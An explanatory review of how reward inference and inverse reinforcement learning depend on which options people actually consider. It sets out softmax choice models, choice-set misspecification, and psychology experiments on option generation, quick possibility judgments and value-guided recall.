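# Human option generation and the inference of values from behavior

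## How values are read from behavior, and why the options matter

Reward inference means estimating what a person values from what they do. Its best-known form is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, which is a numerical score for outcomes, and the machine searches for behavior that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior and searches for a reward that would explain it. This requires an account of how people choose, but the usual accounts leave out what psychologists call option generation, the earlier step in which possible actions come to mind. People think of only a few of the things they could do, and a machine that ignores this can misclassify an option the person never thought of as one they did not want.

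People routinely infer each other's preferences from their choices. *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning* gives the example of a friend who went to see a comedy, and notes that whether we should infer that he likes comedies probably depends on what else was playing. If the cinema was showing nothing else, his going is weak evidence. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) had participants rank 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser preferred a particular item. A model that inverted a rule of choice to infer preferences from choices made predictions in line with their rankings.

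Machines now infer values from behavior at scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned from users' recorded trips how travelers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the accuracy of suggested routes by 15.9% for drivers and 24.1% for two-wheelers. Sun (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, reviews language model alignment as a problem of inferring rewards from human data. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, inferred a reward from 4,000 demonstration answers, written by another language model, by training a classifier to distinguish those answers from their own model's. Here too, the reward comes from contrasting what the demonstrator did with something else that was possible.

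### The softmax rule

To get from acts to values, a learner first needs a rule that runs from values to acts. The common one is softmax choice, or Boltzmann-rational choice, under which better options are likelier but never certain. Jeon, Milli and Dragan, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to interpret demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even the act of switching a robot off. With the letters changed, and for the simplest case, it reads:

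P(o) = exp(β · v(o)) / Σ exp(β · v(x)), where the sum Σ runs over every option x in the set O

Here P(o) is the probability that the person picks option o, and v(o) is what that option is worth to them. The exponential function, exp, turns every value into a positive weight, and each extra unit of value multiplies that weight by a fixed factor. β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they come to pick the best option almost every time. The denominator is the sum of the weights of all the options in O, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

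The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each set of values the person might have, and multiplies it by the probability that someone with those values would act as the person did. Values that made the observed act likely become more credible.

The ratio between the probabilities of any two options depends only on the difference in their values, because the denominator cancels. But the probability of any single act also depends on every other option in O. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two equally good paths lead to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. Under softmax, the chance of going left is one half. If two more paths are added on the right, nearly identical to the one already there, the chance drops to a quarter, though the left path hasn't changed. In their online study, people chose the left path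 47.5% of the time when there was one good path on each side. When there were three on the right, the left path's share fell to 41%, while softmax predicted 23%. Bobu and colleagues concluded that a model should discount near-duplicates. The example also shows that a learner's list of options is a substantive assumption about the person, one that changes the predicted probabilities.

### Which options?

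Jeon and colleagues call an option set explicit when someone has shown it to the person, for example by asking them to pick the better of two robot motions. The learner then knows what the options were. A demonstration has only an implicit set, which they take to be every motion the person could have demonstrated. Nobody has to list these alternatives, and the learner treats the demonstrated motion as preferred to all of them, so in their illustration a single demonstration rules out more candidate rewards than a single comparison does. They also call implicit sets "risky", since the learner never observes the set and may get it wrong. A demonstration is so informative because the person supposedly turned down all the alternatives, and any information that comes from alternatives they never thought of is spurious.

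The Google Maps system illustrates the gap. Its formulas cover all valid paths from origin to destination, an infinite set if loops are allowed. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, who presumably saw a handful of suggested routes and perhaps had one or two of their own in mind.

Feasible options are everything the person could do. Considered options are the feasible ones that came to mind before the choice (economists call these a "consideration set"). Assumed options are those the learner supposes the person chose from, the set O in the formula. The chosen option is the one the learner sees. For someone making dinner, the feasible options are every dish they could make with what is in the kitchen and the shops, the considered options might be pasta, curry and leftovers, the assumed options might be the recipes in a database, and the chosen option is the curry.

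The psychological literature supports distinguishing between what is feasible for a person and what the person considers. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define options as mental "representations of candidates for goal-directed action", and distinguish them from possibilities, the things an agent could physically do. An option may be impossible, as when someone plans to see a painting tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed. There is also almost no limit to what a person could do at any moment (Kalis and colleagues mention standing on one's head and buying eight cans of tomatoes), but people see hardly any of these possibilities as options, and they cannot decide on the rest.

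Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, brought this distinction into reward inference by separating the set the human really chose from and the set the robot assumes. They name two ways the robot's set can be wrong. It may include options the person is unable to take, or options the person didn't notice, as when a shopper notices only the peanuts in the flashy packaging. They also point out that a mistake is easy to catch when the person does something outside the assumed set, because the robot had treated that action as impossible. When the assumed set is too large, the robot gets no such warning, because everything the person does still falls inside it.

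### A worked example

A person has three feasible options, and β = 1. Option A is worth 1 to the person, B is worth 0 and C is worth 2, but C never comes to mind, so the person chooses between A and B. The weights are exp(1) ≈ 2.72 for A and exp(0) = 1 for B, so the person chooses A with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%, and B with probability 27%.

| Option | True value | Share of choices if all three came to mind | Share when C does not come to mind | Value inferred by a learner that assumes all three |
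|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 24% | 73% | 1 |
| B | 0 | 9% | 27% | 0 |
| C | 2 | 67% | 0% | far below 0 |

The learner estimates A and B correctly, because the ratio of their choice probabilities does not depend on C. (Softmax fixes only differences in value, so the table sets B at 0 for convenience.) But it gets C badly wrong. Under softmax, an option of any finite value gets picked occasionally, so the learner infers that an option never picked is very bad, and lowers its estimate further as the record grows. Only the learner's prior keeps the estimate from falling without limit. Even a short record can mislead the learner. Suppose it already has A and B right and watches ten choices. If C were worth 2, making it the best option, and the person were weighing it, ten choices without C would have a probability of about 1 in 57,000. If C were worth −2, the probability would be 70%. The ten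 choices therefore favor a value of −2 over a value of 2 by roughly 40,000 to one.

A second person has the same values for A and B but thinks of C every time and detests it, at −5. Softmax gives C 0.2% of this person's choices and leaves A and B at 73% and 27%. Over a hundred choices, there is an 83% chance that C never appears. The learner then sees the same behavior from both people and draws the same conclusion, which is correct only for the second. Lowering the second person's value for C further makes the two people's choice probabilities as close as one likes, and there are proofs that choices alone cannot distinguish such cases in general. Yet if someone offered them C, the first person would take it two times in three and the second almost never. An assistant that had learned from their past choices would avoid offering C to either of them.

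### Errors that resemble this one

Softmax allows for random error through β, but random error cannot explain why a person never picks C, the best of the three options. It spreads choices across all the options the person is weighing, including C. At β = 0, where choice is purely random, C would get a third of the choices, and at any higher β it would get more. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) makes the general point that when a systematic bias repeatedly keeps someone from choosing a preferred option, a learner that allows only for random noise may conclude that the person does not prefer it.

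Their own cases concern other biases, including false beliefs. In one, a walker takes a long way round and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. She may have been avoiding the temptation of a donut shop, or she may have been heading for the Noodle Shop without knowing it was closed. In the second explanation, she considered the Noodle Shop but was wrong about what would happen when she got there. In the formula, a false belief leaves the option in the sum but gives it the wrong value, while a failure of option generation removes it from the sum. Correct information fixes a false belief, but a person who never thought of C may already know every relevant fact about it and need only a reminder.

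The learner can also be the one missing information. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider records, such as medical ones, that omit something the decision-maker could see at the time. Sound decisions then look poor and the learned reward is misleading, even though the decision-maker overlooked nothing.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) come closer to the present case in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, which deals with objects that people overlook. In their simulated driving task, a car that moves onto ice slips sideways with probability 0.4 and may hit a parked car. A simulated driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one of two patches, and a driver with a strong tendency crosses both. A learner that assumes full attention could attribute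 these crossings to a taste for risk. The driver did consider crossing the patch but misjudged the consequences by overlooking a feature of the road, so the error is closer to a false belief than to an option that never came to mind.

Physical inability is the hardest case to distinguish formally from not thinking of an option. If the person cannot do C, its absence from the record carries no information about its value, so the learner should drop C from the sum, just as it should when C never came to mind. In practice, an observer can often check from outside whether a shop was open or a shelf was within reach, but not whether a thought occurred to someone. A reminder also makes C available to a person who had not thought of it, but does nothing for a person who cannot do it.

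### What decides which options come to mind

The harm from this error depends on which options fail to come to mind, and how regularly. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues note that a person could eat thousands of things on any evening, but participants in their experiments typically reported having considered between two and four options. Suppose C, the best option in the example above, came to mind on a random half of occasions. The person would then choose it a third of the time, and the learner would estimate its value at about 0.6 instead of 2. The learner would no longer rank C as the worst option, but would still rank it below A.

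The omissions are unlikely to be random, though. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. *The psychological representation of modality* (2018) adds that when people talk about what is possible, they often ignore whatever would violate physics, probability or morality.

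These influences would mislead a learner in different ways. If value governs what comes to mind, the missing options are mostly poor ones, and a learner that rates them low will often be right by luck. It would go wrong mainly where an option's general value, how good it has usually been, differs from its value in the present situation. Steak, for example, may usually be a fine dinner, but not when a vegetarian comes to eat. If frequency governs, the learner will infer that people dislike unfamiliar things, however good they are. If norms govern, it will infer that a person weighed a forbidden act and found it repugnant, when the act never crossed their mind. It may then be unable to predict what that person would do if the thought did occur.

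A definition of option generation does not settle which of these is closest to the truth. In *Option generation in decision-making research*, Kolodny (2013) complained that the paper by Kalis and colleagues explains what option generation is but not how people do it, and he asked for computational models that experiments could test. For reward inference, such work has to establish how strongly values, frequency and norms each shape what comes to mind. This is hard to study because good things tend to be common, and permitted things tend to be both good and common, so an experiment has to find or build cases in which the three do not coincide.

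## Experiments on first thoughts and quick judgments of what is possible

Psychologists have tried to separate the effects of value, frequency and norms with tasks that don't involve making a decision. Participants type the first number they think of, or say within a second and a half whether a person in a story could do a certain thing. Because nothing depends on the answers, experimenters can choose or invent material in which what is common differs from what is good, and see which the answers are closer to. Applying these results to real choices takes a further argument, and parts of that argument are weak.

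### What counts as normal

Bear and Knobe (2017) argued in *Normality* that people's notion of what is normal depends on how good a thing is as well as how common it is. They asked 92 online participants about 20 quantities, such as daily hours of television. About a third of the participants estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount and a third gave the normal amount. For television, the mean answer for the normal amount was 3.03 hours, which fell between the means for the ideal (2.34) and the average (4.00).

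The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance. Bear and Knobe also ran a regression, which estimates how much each predictor contributes while holding the other fixed. Both averages and ideals predicted the normal amount, with coefficients of .70 and .33. But the normal amount was not always shifted from the average toward the ideal. Participants put a doctor's normal lateness at 18.5 minutes, slightly above their average of 17.8, although their ideal was about four.

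The result might have reflected a quirk of the word "normal", so Bear and Knobe tested whether people also mix the average and the ideal in other judgments. The ideal had only a slight influence on the point at which people begin to call an amount "large" (.04, against .97 for the average). It had much more influence on which examples of a category people find typical (.39, against .52 for the average). For example, participants gave the highest rating for being average to a grandmother who loves her grandchildren but is sometimes grumpy and wants to be alone. They rated a sweet grandmother who tells stories and knits in front of her grandchildren as less average but more typical.

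These are all correlations between answers, so Bear and Knobe also manipulated the average and the ideal directly. They showed 302 people pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, for one second each, with a grade for how well each one hunts. The lengths clustered toward the short or the long end, and the computer drew the ideal length at random for each participant, so the ideal was independent of the average. Participants then moved a slider to produce a normal stagnar. Both the average (.23) and the ideal (.32) affected the length they chose. In a control group asked to produce an average stagnar, the ideal shifted answers slightly in the opposite direction (−.17), which rules out the explanation that good stagnars had distorted people's memory of the average.

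Still, Bear and Knobe asked for a judgment, and goodness can enter a judgment without having any part in which thoughts arise.

### The first number that comes to mind

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, took the judgment out. They showed 100 people phrases such as "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day", beside a clock counting down from five seconds, and asked for the first number that came to mind. Another 100 people estimated either averages or ideals. The list had 40 everyday quantities, and each person saw 20 of them. A few of the mean answers:

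| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 3.38 | 1.63 | 2.87 |
| Sugary drinks a week | 9.17 | 2.41 | 5.91 |
| Times checking one's phone a day | 28.57 | 7.68 | 16.57 |
| Hours of sleep a night | 6.69 | 7.84 | 7.32 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 4.00 | 5.58 | 6.33 |
| Drinks a "frat bro" has in a weekend | 11.12 | 6.63 | 15.64 |

Averages predicted the first numbers with a coefficient of .77, and ideals with a coefficient of .18. The data favored a model with both predictors over one with averages alone by 709 to one, after a penalty for the extra predictor. The coefficient for averages is large partly because the quantities differ in scale, with answers in the thousands for daily calories but not for coffee. The position of the first number is easier to interpret. It lay between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 quantities, about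 twice as many as expected by chance. The other 14 include the last two rows of the table. For the fraternity member, the first number was on the opposite side of the average from the ideal, perhaps because the phrase brings a caricature to mind.

A second experiment tested how frequency and goodness combine. Bear and colleagues told 400 people about "flubbing", an invented hobby. Half read that doctors warn against more than a few minutes a week, and the other half read that doctors recommend as much as possible. Participants then saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, one person at a time, with a health grade for each amount. For some participants the amounts clustered around 45 minutes, and for others around 35 and 75. Then, without warning, the experimenters asked them for the first number of minutes that came to mind.

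The first number that came to mind averaged 33.8 minutes when flubbing was unhealthy and 60.5 when it was healthy. Participants' estimates of the average amount differed much less, at 40.8 and 49.5 minutes. So the first number did not just reflect what people believed to be common.

Bear and colleagues compared three formulas for the chance that x minutes comes to mind:

- Control: Stat(x) + C
- Additive: w₁ · Stat(x) + w₂ · Ideal(x) + C
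- Multiplicative: Stat(x) · Ideal(x) + C

Stat(x) is how common x minutes was among the 100 people, and Ideal(x) is how good it was. C is a small constant, which gives every number some chance of coming up, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. When flubbing was healthy, goodness was 1 from 80 minutes upward, and below that

Ideal(x) = exp(c · (x − 80)) + b

where c sets how steeply goodness falls off and b is a floor. The unhealthy version mirrors this, with goodness falling as x rises above 20. Bear and colleagues fitted each formula to all the answers at once. In the table, a lower negative log likelihood means a better fit.

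| Model | Free parameters | Negative log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | 1,674 |
| Additive | 5 | 1,642 |
| Multiplicative | 3 | 1,567 |

The product beat the sum by a factor of more than 10³², although the sum had two more adjustable parameters. These ratios only rank the three candidate formulas against each other. Where the amounts had a single peak, even the product gave bad amounts somewhat more weight than participants did.

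The fitted values were c = 0.084 and b = 0.047, which make goodness fall by roughly half for every eight minutes short of 80, until it levels off near the floor. In the version where flubbing is healthy and the amounts cluster around 45 minutes, 40 minutes is nearly four times as common as 70 but has about a sixth of its goodness (0.08 against 0.48). Multiplying how common each amount is by its goodness makes 70 minutes about one and a half times as likely to come to mind as 40.

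Whether people add or multiply an option's goodness and frequency matters a good deal for reward inference. Suppose one dish is excellent but rare, with a goodness of 1 and a frequency of 0.02, and another is passable and common, with 0.5 for each. If people add the two values with equal weights, the dishes score 1.02 and 1.00 and come to mind about equally often. If they multiply, the dishes score 0.02 and 0.25, so the excellent dish comes to mind less than a tenth as often as the passable one. If option generation works like the flubbing task, an unfamiliar option rarely comes to mind even when it is very good, and a learner that assumes the person considered every option will underrate the options that are both very good and rare.

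Bear and colleagues suggested that a mind might work like this because nobody can examine every possible action, and a useful shortcut is to consider only the reasonably common ones that also seem fairly good. This excludes traveling to the moon because it is rare and robbing a bank because it is bad.

They also checked whether extra information of any kind would have shifted the answers. A further 101 people saw the amounts from one of the unhealthy versions. Some saw health labels running from "very good" to "very bad", and others saw the altitude at which each person had flubbed, assigned by the same rule. The first numbers averaged 34.6 minutes with the health labels and 41.2 with the altitudes. The difference weakly supports a specific role for goodness (p = .038). The journal version, *What comes to mind?* (2020), has three experiments instead of two and emphasizes thoughts that people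 sample by default, with no explicit goal.

The altitude control does not rule out the possibility that participants were giving advice. They could have read "Number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day" as a request for a suitable number, and could have read a question about flubbing the same way after seeing a hundred health grades. Participants who did so would lean toward the ideal in their answers. The control group would show no such lean, because nobody would take a label about altitude as a reason to recommend a number.

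In later work, Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz (2025) studied 397 children aged four to nine and 189 adults in *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"*. The conference version, *Children use positive prescriptive information when asked to predict random samples* (2024), used a fictional tool that worked better or worse depending on its length. Children leaned toward the best tool whatever the question was. Adults did so when asked for the first tool that came to mind, but they ignored how good the tools were when asked for a random sample. These results do not settle whether adults favored the best tool because first thoughts really do favor good things or because they heard the open question as a request for a good example.

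Kominsky and colleagues also found that the pull on attention arose when people knew which tools were good, but not when the only salient information was about which tools were bad. If the same holds for actions, people would fail to think of a forbidden act mainly because better ones come to mind instead, not because its badness deters them from thinking of it. Experiments on quick judgments of possibility suggest a stronger effect, in which an act's badness itself leads people to exclude it.

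### Possible or impossible, in a second and a half

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, noted that people make many judgments that depend on alternatives, such as who caused an accident or who acted freely, without apparent effort. They proposed that people have a default sense of what is possible, which differs from what they would conclude on reflection. To study it, they made people answer too fast to reflect.

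In one of the stories in Phillips (2017), Josh is driving to the airport to catch a flight when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. Participants judged whether it would be possible for him to do various things, such as hail a taxi (an ordinary event), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), sell the car for a ride to the airport (irrational), sneak onto public transportation (immoral) or teleport (physically impossible). There were 144 such events across the stories. Half the participants had less than 1.5 seconds for each answer, and the other half had as long as they liked.

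In *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips (2017) reports that participants in a hurry called immoral and irrational events impossible almost 40% of the time, while those who reflected rarely did. Hurrying had a somewhat smaller effect on judgments of irrational events than of immoral ones, and it hardly changed judgments of ordinary events. Hurried participants were, however, somewhat more willing to call physically impossible events possible.

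Two further studies in the paper tested how far this default extends. In one, participants judged what someone "could", "might" or "may" do, along with similar expressions. Under time pressure, all of these judgments matched judgments of what the person ought to do more closely. The other study was about force. Saying that someone was forced to act means roughly that they had no real alternative, so it depends on what counts as an alternative. Phillips reports that judgments of force followed the hurried sense of what was possible rather than the reflective one. This is the most useful of the three studies for this report because it connects the hurried answers to a judgment that people make without being asked what is possible.

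In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022) repeated the possibility task with 192 new participants, 12 stories and 240 actions. In one story, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class, which includes a child with a nut allergy. Just before serving the cake, she discovers that it contains nuts. She might serve ice cream, lie that the cake is nut-free, postpone the party for a month or zap the nuts away. Time pressure again made people more likely to call immoral and irrational actions impossible.

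The researchers mainly wanted to know whether what seems possible also influences what seems permissible. Another 584 people, some in a hurry and some not, each answered one of five questions about permissibility, such as whether an action would be acceptable, whether others should allow it, or whether the person should do it. For each action, the researchers computed the share of people who said yes to each question. They then correlated these shares across actions, so that a correlation of 1 would mean that two questions ranked the actions identically. For immoral actions, the mean correlation between questions was only .23 among people who took their time, since an act can be tolerable without being what one should do. Among people who had to hurry, it was .83. Time pressure also made people less willing to permit improbable, irrational and physically impossible actions, even though such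 actions need not be wrong. For example, it would be lucky for Emily to discover a nut-free cake in the house, and it would harm nobody.

Phillips is an author of both papers, so an independent test carries more weight. Watkins and Brandt (2019) ran one in *The moral landscape of war* as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data, so a failed result is hard to leave unpublished. Watkins and Brandt found the effect again in everyday settings, and also found that it depends on how immoral the act is, as in the difference between killing a person and torturing a child. FORRT's *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication on record and marks it successful.

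Watkins and Brandt also added a war setting, in which soldiers may kill combatants but not civilians, and predicted that people's sense of what was possible would follow those rules. The setting did not change the effect in the way they expected. One possible explanation is that quick judgments apply everyday norms and are slow to take in the norms of an unusual situation. Participants who have never been to war may also have no quick grasp of its rules, so soldiers might answer differently. The question matters for a learner that predicts which acts a person overlooks, because its predictions would depend on whose norms, and which setting's, it uses.

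### Haste, guessing and the meaning of "possible"

Acierno and colleagues considered whether people in a hurry simply say no more often or guess. Hurried people judged physically impossible events to be more possible, whereas a general lean toward "no" should make every kind of event look less possible.

Guessing is harder to rule out from the averages alone. It should move answers toward an even split, and much of the change in the possibility judgments fits this. The share of immoral events judged impossible rose from a low level to almost 40%, and physically impossible events were judged possible more often. Judgments of ordinary events didn't change, but those events are also the easiest to judge. Participants who guessed whenever time ran out on a difficult item would produce a similar pattern.

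The correlations are better evidence. If time pressure had made people guess more, their answers to different questions should have been less correlated, because random answers are unrelated. Acierno and colleagues found that time pressure made moral judgments correlate more strongly with each other and with judgments of possibility. They interpret this as a sign of a shared default.

But the shared default may be a quick, all-purpose evaluation rather than a sense of what is possible. Someone who has a second to answer may swap the question for an easier one, such as whether the action seems sensible, and give the same answer whether the word on the screen is "possible", "acceptable" or "should". That would produce the rise in agreement, and it would also explain why people in a hurry disapprove of finding a nut-free cake.

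A related doubt is about how participants understood the question. "I could not leave the room" may mean that the door was locked or that the speaker had a duty to stay. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, point out that even the participants whom Acierno and colleagues told to reflect called immoral actions impossible more than 25% of the time. It is hard to believe that so many considered answers mean that Emily is incapable of lying about a cake. Presumably some people took the question to be about what she is allowed to do. If so, some hurried participants did too, and part of the effect of haste could come from how people read the question. The finding that "could" and "may" converge on "ought" under time pressure is open to the same doubt, since "may" already expresses permission.

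The best test of this reading comes from young children, who say that wrongdoing is impossible even with no time limit. In the earlier experiments that Pabla and colleagues review, children often said that a person could not steal, lie to a parent or wear pajamas to school. They also said that no one could own a pet peacock. Because "could not" may mean "is not allowed to", some researchers had asked instead whether an event would take magic. Children often said yes, but less often than they had said that the event could not happen, and mostly at or below chance.

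Pabla and colleagues asked instead about what has actually happened. They gave 159 children aged four to seven a list of ordinary, improbable and immoral events. Half the children were asked whether someone "could" do each one, and half whether someone "has ever" done it. The immoral events were familiar ones: cheating in a game, breaking a plate on purpose, ripping up someone's drawing and tripping someone. If children had been hearing "could" as "may", their denials should have disappeared when they were asked whether someone "has ever" done it, since that question cannot be about permission.

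Across both questions, four-year-olds still mostly rejected the immoral events, and children did not mostly accept them until about six years and four months. Children were slightly readier to say that immoral events had happened than that they could happen, as the ambiguity would predict, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = .055). In a second experiment, 61 children aged five to seven heard that someone claimed to have done one of these things, and said whether the claim could be true. Their answers about immoral acts were at chance, and they were no more accepting than children of the same ages who had been asked the "could someone" question.

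So misreading "could" is not the main explanation for children, which makes it less likely to be the whole explanation for adults. But adults know more about the uses of modal words, and the 25% figure on reflection still needs explaining. Pabla and colleagues ask whether adults in a hurry would also deny that immoral events have ever happened. Confusion about permission would not easily explain such a denial.

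### From a hurried "impossible" to an option that never comes to mind

Even if the effect is real and concerns possibility, it does not show that immoral options fail to come to mind when people choose. In their 2019 review, Phillips and colleagues connect the two through a single theory of many cognitive tasks, in which the same kinds of action come to mind by default whether a person is planning, explaining or judging. The theory predicts results like the one about force, but no one in the tasks described so far both generates an action and has to choose one.

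The main gap is that the experimenter supplies the option in the possibility task. When hurried participants judge it impossible for Josh to sneak onto a bus, they may be applying a filter that would have kept the idea from occurring to them, or they may be quickly rejecting an idea already in mind. An observer who sees only that Josh never sneaks onto buses cannot tell whether he rejects the idea or never thinks of it, and the difference matters for reward inference. A learner that assumes he weighed the option and found it unattractive is roughly right if he thought of it and immediately dismissed it as out of the question, and goes wrong only if it never occurred to him.

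Even in a hurry, participants called immoral events possible about 60% of the time. A learner that responded to these studies by removing every forbidden act from its assumed options would therefore overcorrect, and would lose real evidence that people reject such acts. The averages also do not show whether everyone excludes some immoral acts or some people exclude most of them, which a learner would need to know to infer one person's values.

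Participants judged what other people, Josh or Emily, could do, and had nothing to gain themselves from sneaking or lying. In a Harvard interview published by Medical Xpress as *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Cushman and Phillips suggested that people may switch between two ways of thinking. One is limited by morality and governs people's own actions and their thoughts about those close to them. The other allows for bad behavior by others, because it would be dangerous never to expect any. The moral limit would then be stronger in a person's own choices than in judgments about strangers, and the inference from these judgments to option generation depends on this. But Josh and Emily are strangers, and the limit still appeared, so the experiments do not yet support the division. Someone who badly needs to catch a flight also has more reason than an onlooker to keep searching for options,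 and might think of the bus after all.

Children provide the clearest reason for caution. Pabla and colleagues note that young children lie, cheat, steal and hit, and protest when others break the rules. A four-year-old who says that nobody could cheat in a game may well have cheated in one. If so, the option did come to mind when there was something to win. Pabla and colleagues suggest that children answer questions about people in general from their beliefs about what people can do, instead of from their memories. Adults may do the same when they have one second to answer a question about Josh, yet still think of the bus when their own car breaks down.

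## Experiments that record options during a decision

Testing whether a person making a decision would think of the bus requires recording both the choice and the options that came to mind before it. Morris and colleagues did this in nine experiments, with 3,972 participants after exclusions. They gave people a decision and then asked which options had come to mind while they were making it. They hypothesized that general value guides which options come to mind and present value guides the choice among them. General value is already stored and takes almost no effort to look up, while present value takes thought to work out.

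The dishes a person usually enjoys are mostly the ones they would enjoy tonight, so on an ordinary evening it is hard to tell which of the two kinds of value brings a dish to mind. Morris and colleagues therefore adapted devaluation, a procedure from research on animal learning. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. A rat that works out what pressing will bring stops at once, while one that relies on a stored value for pressing carries on, because that value reflects past meals and changes only with new experience. With people, an experimenter can change an option's value by describing an unusual situation, then check which options still come to mind.

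### Dinner after dental surgery

In Study 1, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid foods that have seeds, need a lot of chewing or are moist. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for themselves. They then listed up to eight foods that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and for how good it would be under the doctor's restrictions. The two ratings were almost unrelated (r = .07), so the scenario had separated a food's general value from its value in that situation, as intended.

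Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it, while 49% scored above the midpoint for suitability that night and 33% below it. When both ratings were entered in one regression, general liking predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did (β = .47 versus .16). But of the foods people chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability and only 3% below it, and general liking had no reliable effect on choice.

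Study 2 made the cook's own tastes even less relevant. People planned a meal for a friend on crutches who had similar restrictions, knowing they would eat none of it themselves. General value again predicted what came to mind much better than present value did (.57 versus .17).

These results depend on people's memory of what they had been thinking. Morris and colleagues chose to ask afterwards because asking during the decision might have changed it. In a pilot study with 599 people, the average list had 3.7 foods, and people who had 25 seconds to choose a dinner reported about 0.7 more foods than people who had five seconds. So the reports reflect how long people had been thinking, but they may also be selective. Someone who considered five dishes may find it easier to remember the three they like, and the list would then exaggerate how much people's liking for a dish affected whether they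 thought of it.

A more serious gap is that nobody knows which foods failed to come to mind. Morris and colleagues filled it with Bayes' rule:

P(comes to mind | ratings) = P(ratings | came to mind) × P(comes to mind) / P(ratings)

Here P(ratings) is how common such ratings are among all the foods the person could have thought of. Morris and colleagues divided each rating into high and low and assumed that all the combinations were equally common, which let them ignore this term. But people learn to cook what they enjoy eating. Someone who can cook five dishes they like for every one they dislike would produce roughly the 66-to-13 split by thinking of dishes at random. Morris and colleagues reply that daily life tends to offer many poor options and a few good ones, though they grant that food may differ.

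The same assumption probably understates the influence of present value. Few dishes are soft, dry and free of seeds. If only one in ten is suitable but half the foods on a person's list are, then the restrictions strongly affected what came to mind. The dinner studies are therefore good evidence that unsuitable favorites come to mind, but weak evidence that general value matters three times as much as present value.

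### The months of the year

Morris and colleagues avoided this problem in Studies 4 to 7 by using options that everyone knows, the twelve months, and by setting their values at random. The basic task had three steps:

1. **Training.** Each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, in a different random order for each participant. On each of 132 trials, people chose between two months and then saw what both were worth. Their points counted toward a cash bonus.
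2. **Decision.** People had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. They earned one cent for an A, two for a B and so on, which made May the best answer and February the worst. The instructions stressed that the points from training had no bearing on this.
3. **Report.** The twelve months appeared one at a time, and people said whether each had come to mind.

| Study | People analyzed | Effect of training value on what came to mind (β) | p |
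|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 324 | .23 | .011 |
| 5 (preregistered replication) | 373 | .15 | .023, one-tailed |
| 6 | 326 | .28 | .043 |
| 7, months that gained points | about half of 1,787 | .15 | .004 |
| 7, months that lost points | about half of 1,787 | .03 | .63 |

Months that had been valuable in training came to mind more often, even though their training value no longer mattered. Once a month came to mind, its third letter determined whether people chose it, and its training value had no detectable effect on the choice.

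The effects on what came to mind are small, though the coefficients come from a logistic regression and so aren't comparable with those for dinners. If the month worth one point came to mind half the time, the month worth twelve points would come to mind 59% of the time by the estimate from Study 4 and 56% by the estimate from Study 5. Morris and colleagues recruited online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded about a third of them, including anyone who picked the better month on fewer than 70% of the training trials. The estimates therefore describe people who had learned the values well. Half an hour of training may also be a poor substitute for years of experience with dinners.

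In the combined data from Studies 4 to 6, the very worst months came to mind more often than slightly better ones. Morris and colleagues attribute this to salience, since extremes stand out. Value still had an effect after they accounted for salience.

Salience could also explain the main result, because the best months had the largest numbers, and large numbers may come to mind more easily whether or not they are good. To test this, Study 7 had half the participants learn months that lost between 1 and 12 points. These participants should have thought more of the months with small losses if good options come to mind, and more of the months with large losses if large numbers do. Neither pattern appeared. Averaged over both halves of the study, value still had a significant effect (β = .09), which Morris and colleagues count in favor of their hypothesis, but most of that effect comes from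 the participants whose months gained points. The researchers suggest that the two tendencies may have canceled out, or that only values learned from gains guide what comes to mind. For now, a learner that infers values from behavior has little reason to assume that someone choosing among losses, such as which bill to leave unpaid, thinks first of the least harmful one.

### Estimating the considered options from choices

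In an earlier experiment from the same group, reported in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018) taught people point values for fourteen nouns, such as "basket" and "machine". Half the words were worth 0 to 2 points and half 8 to 10. People then made eight timed decisions, such as naming the word with the most vertical lines in its letters, without reporting what came to mind. The points were again irrelevant to these decisions, yet people chose high-value words slightly more often than chance would predict (p = .01).

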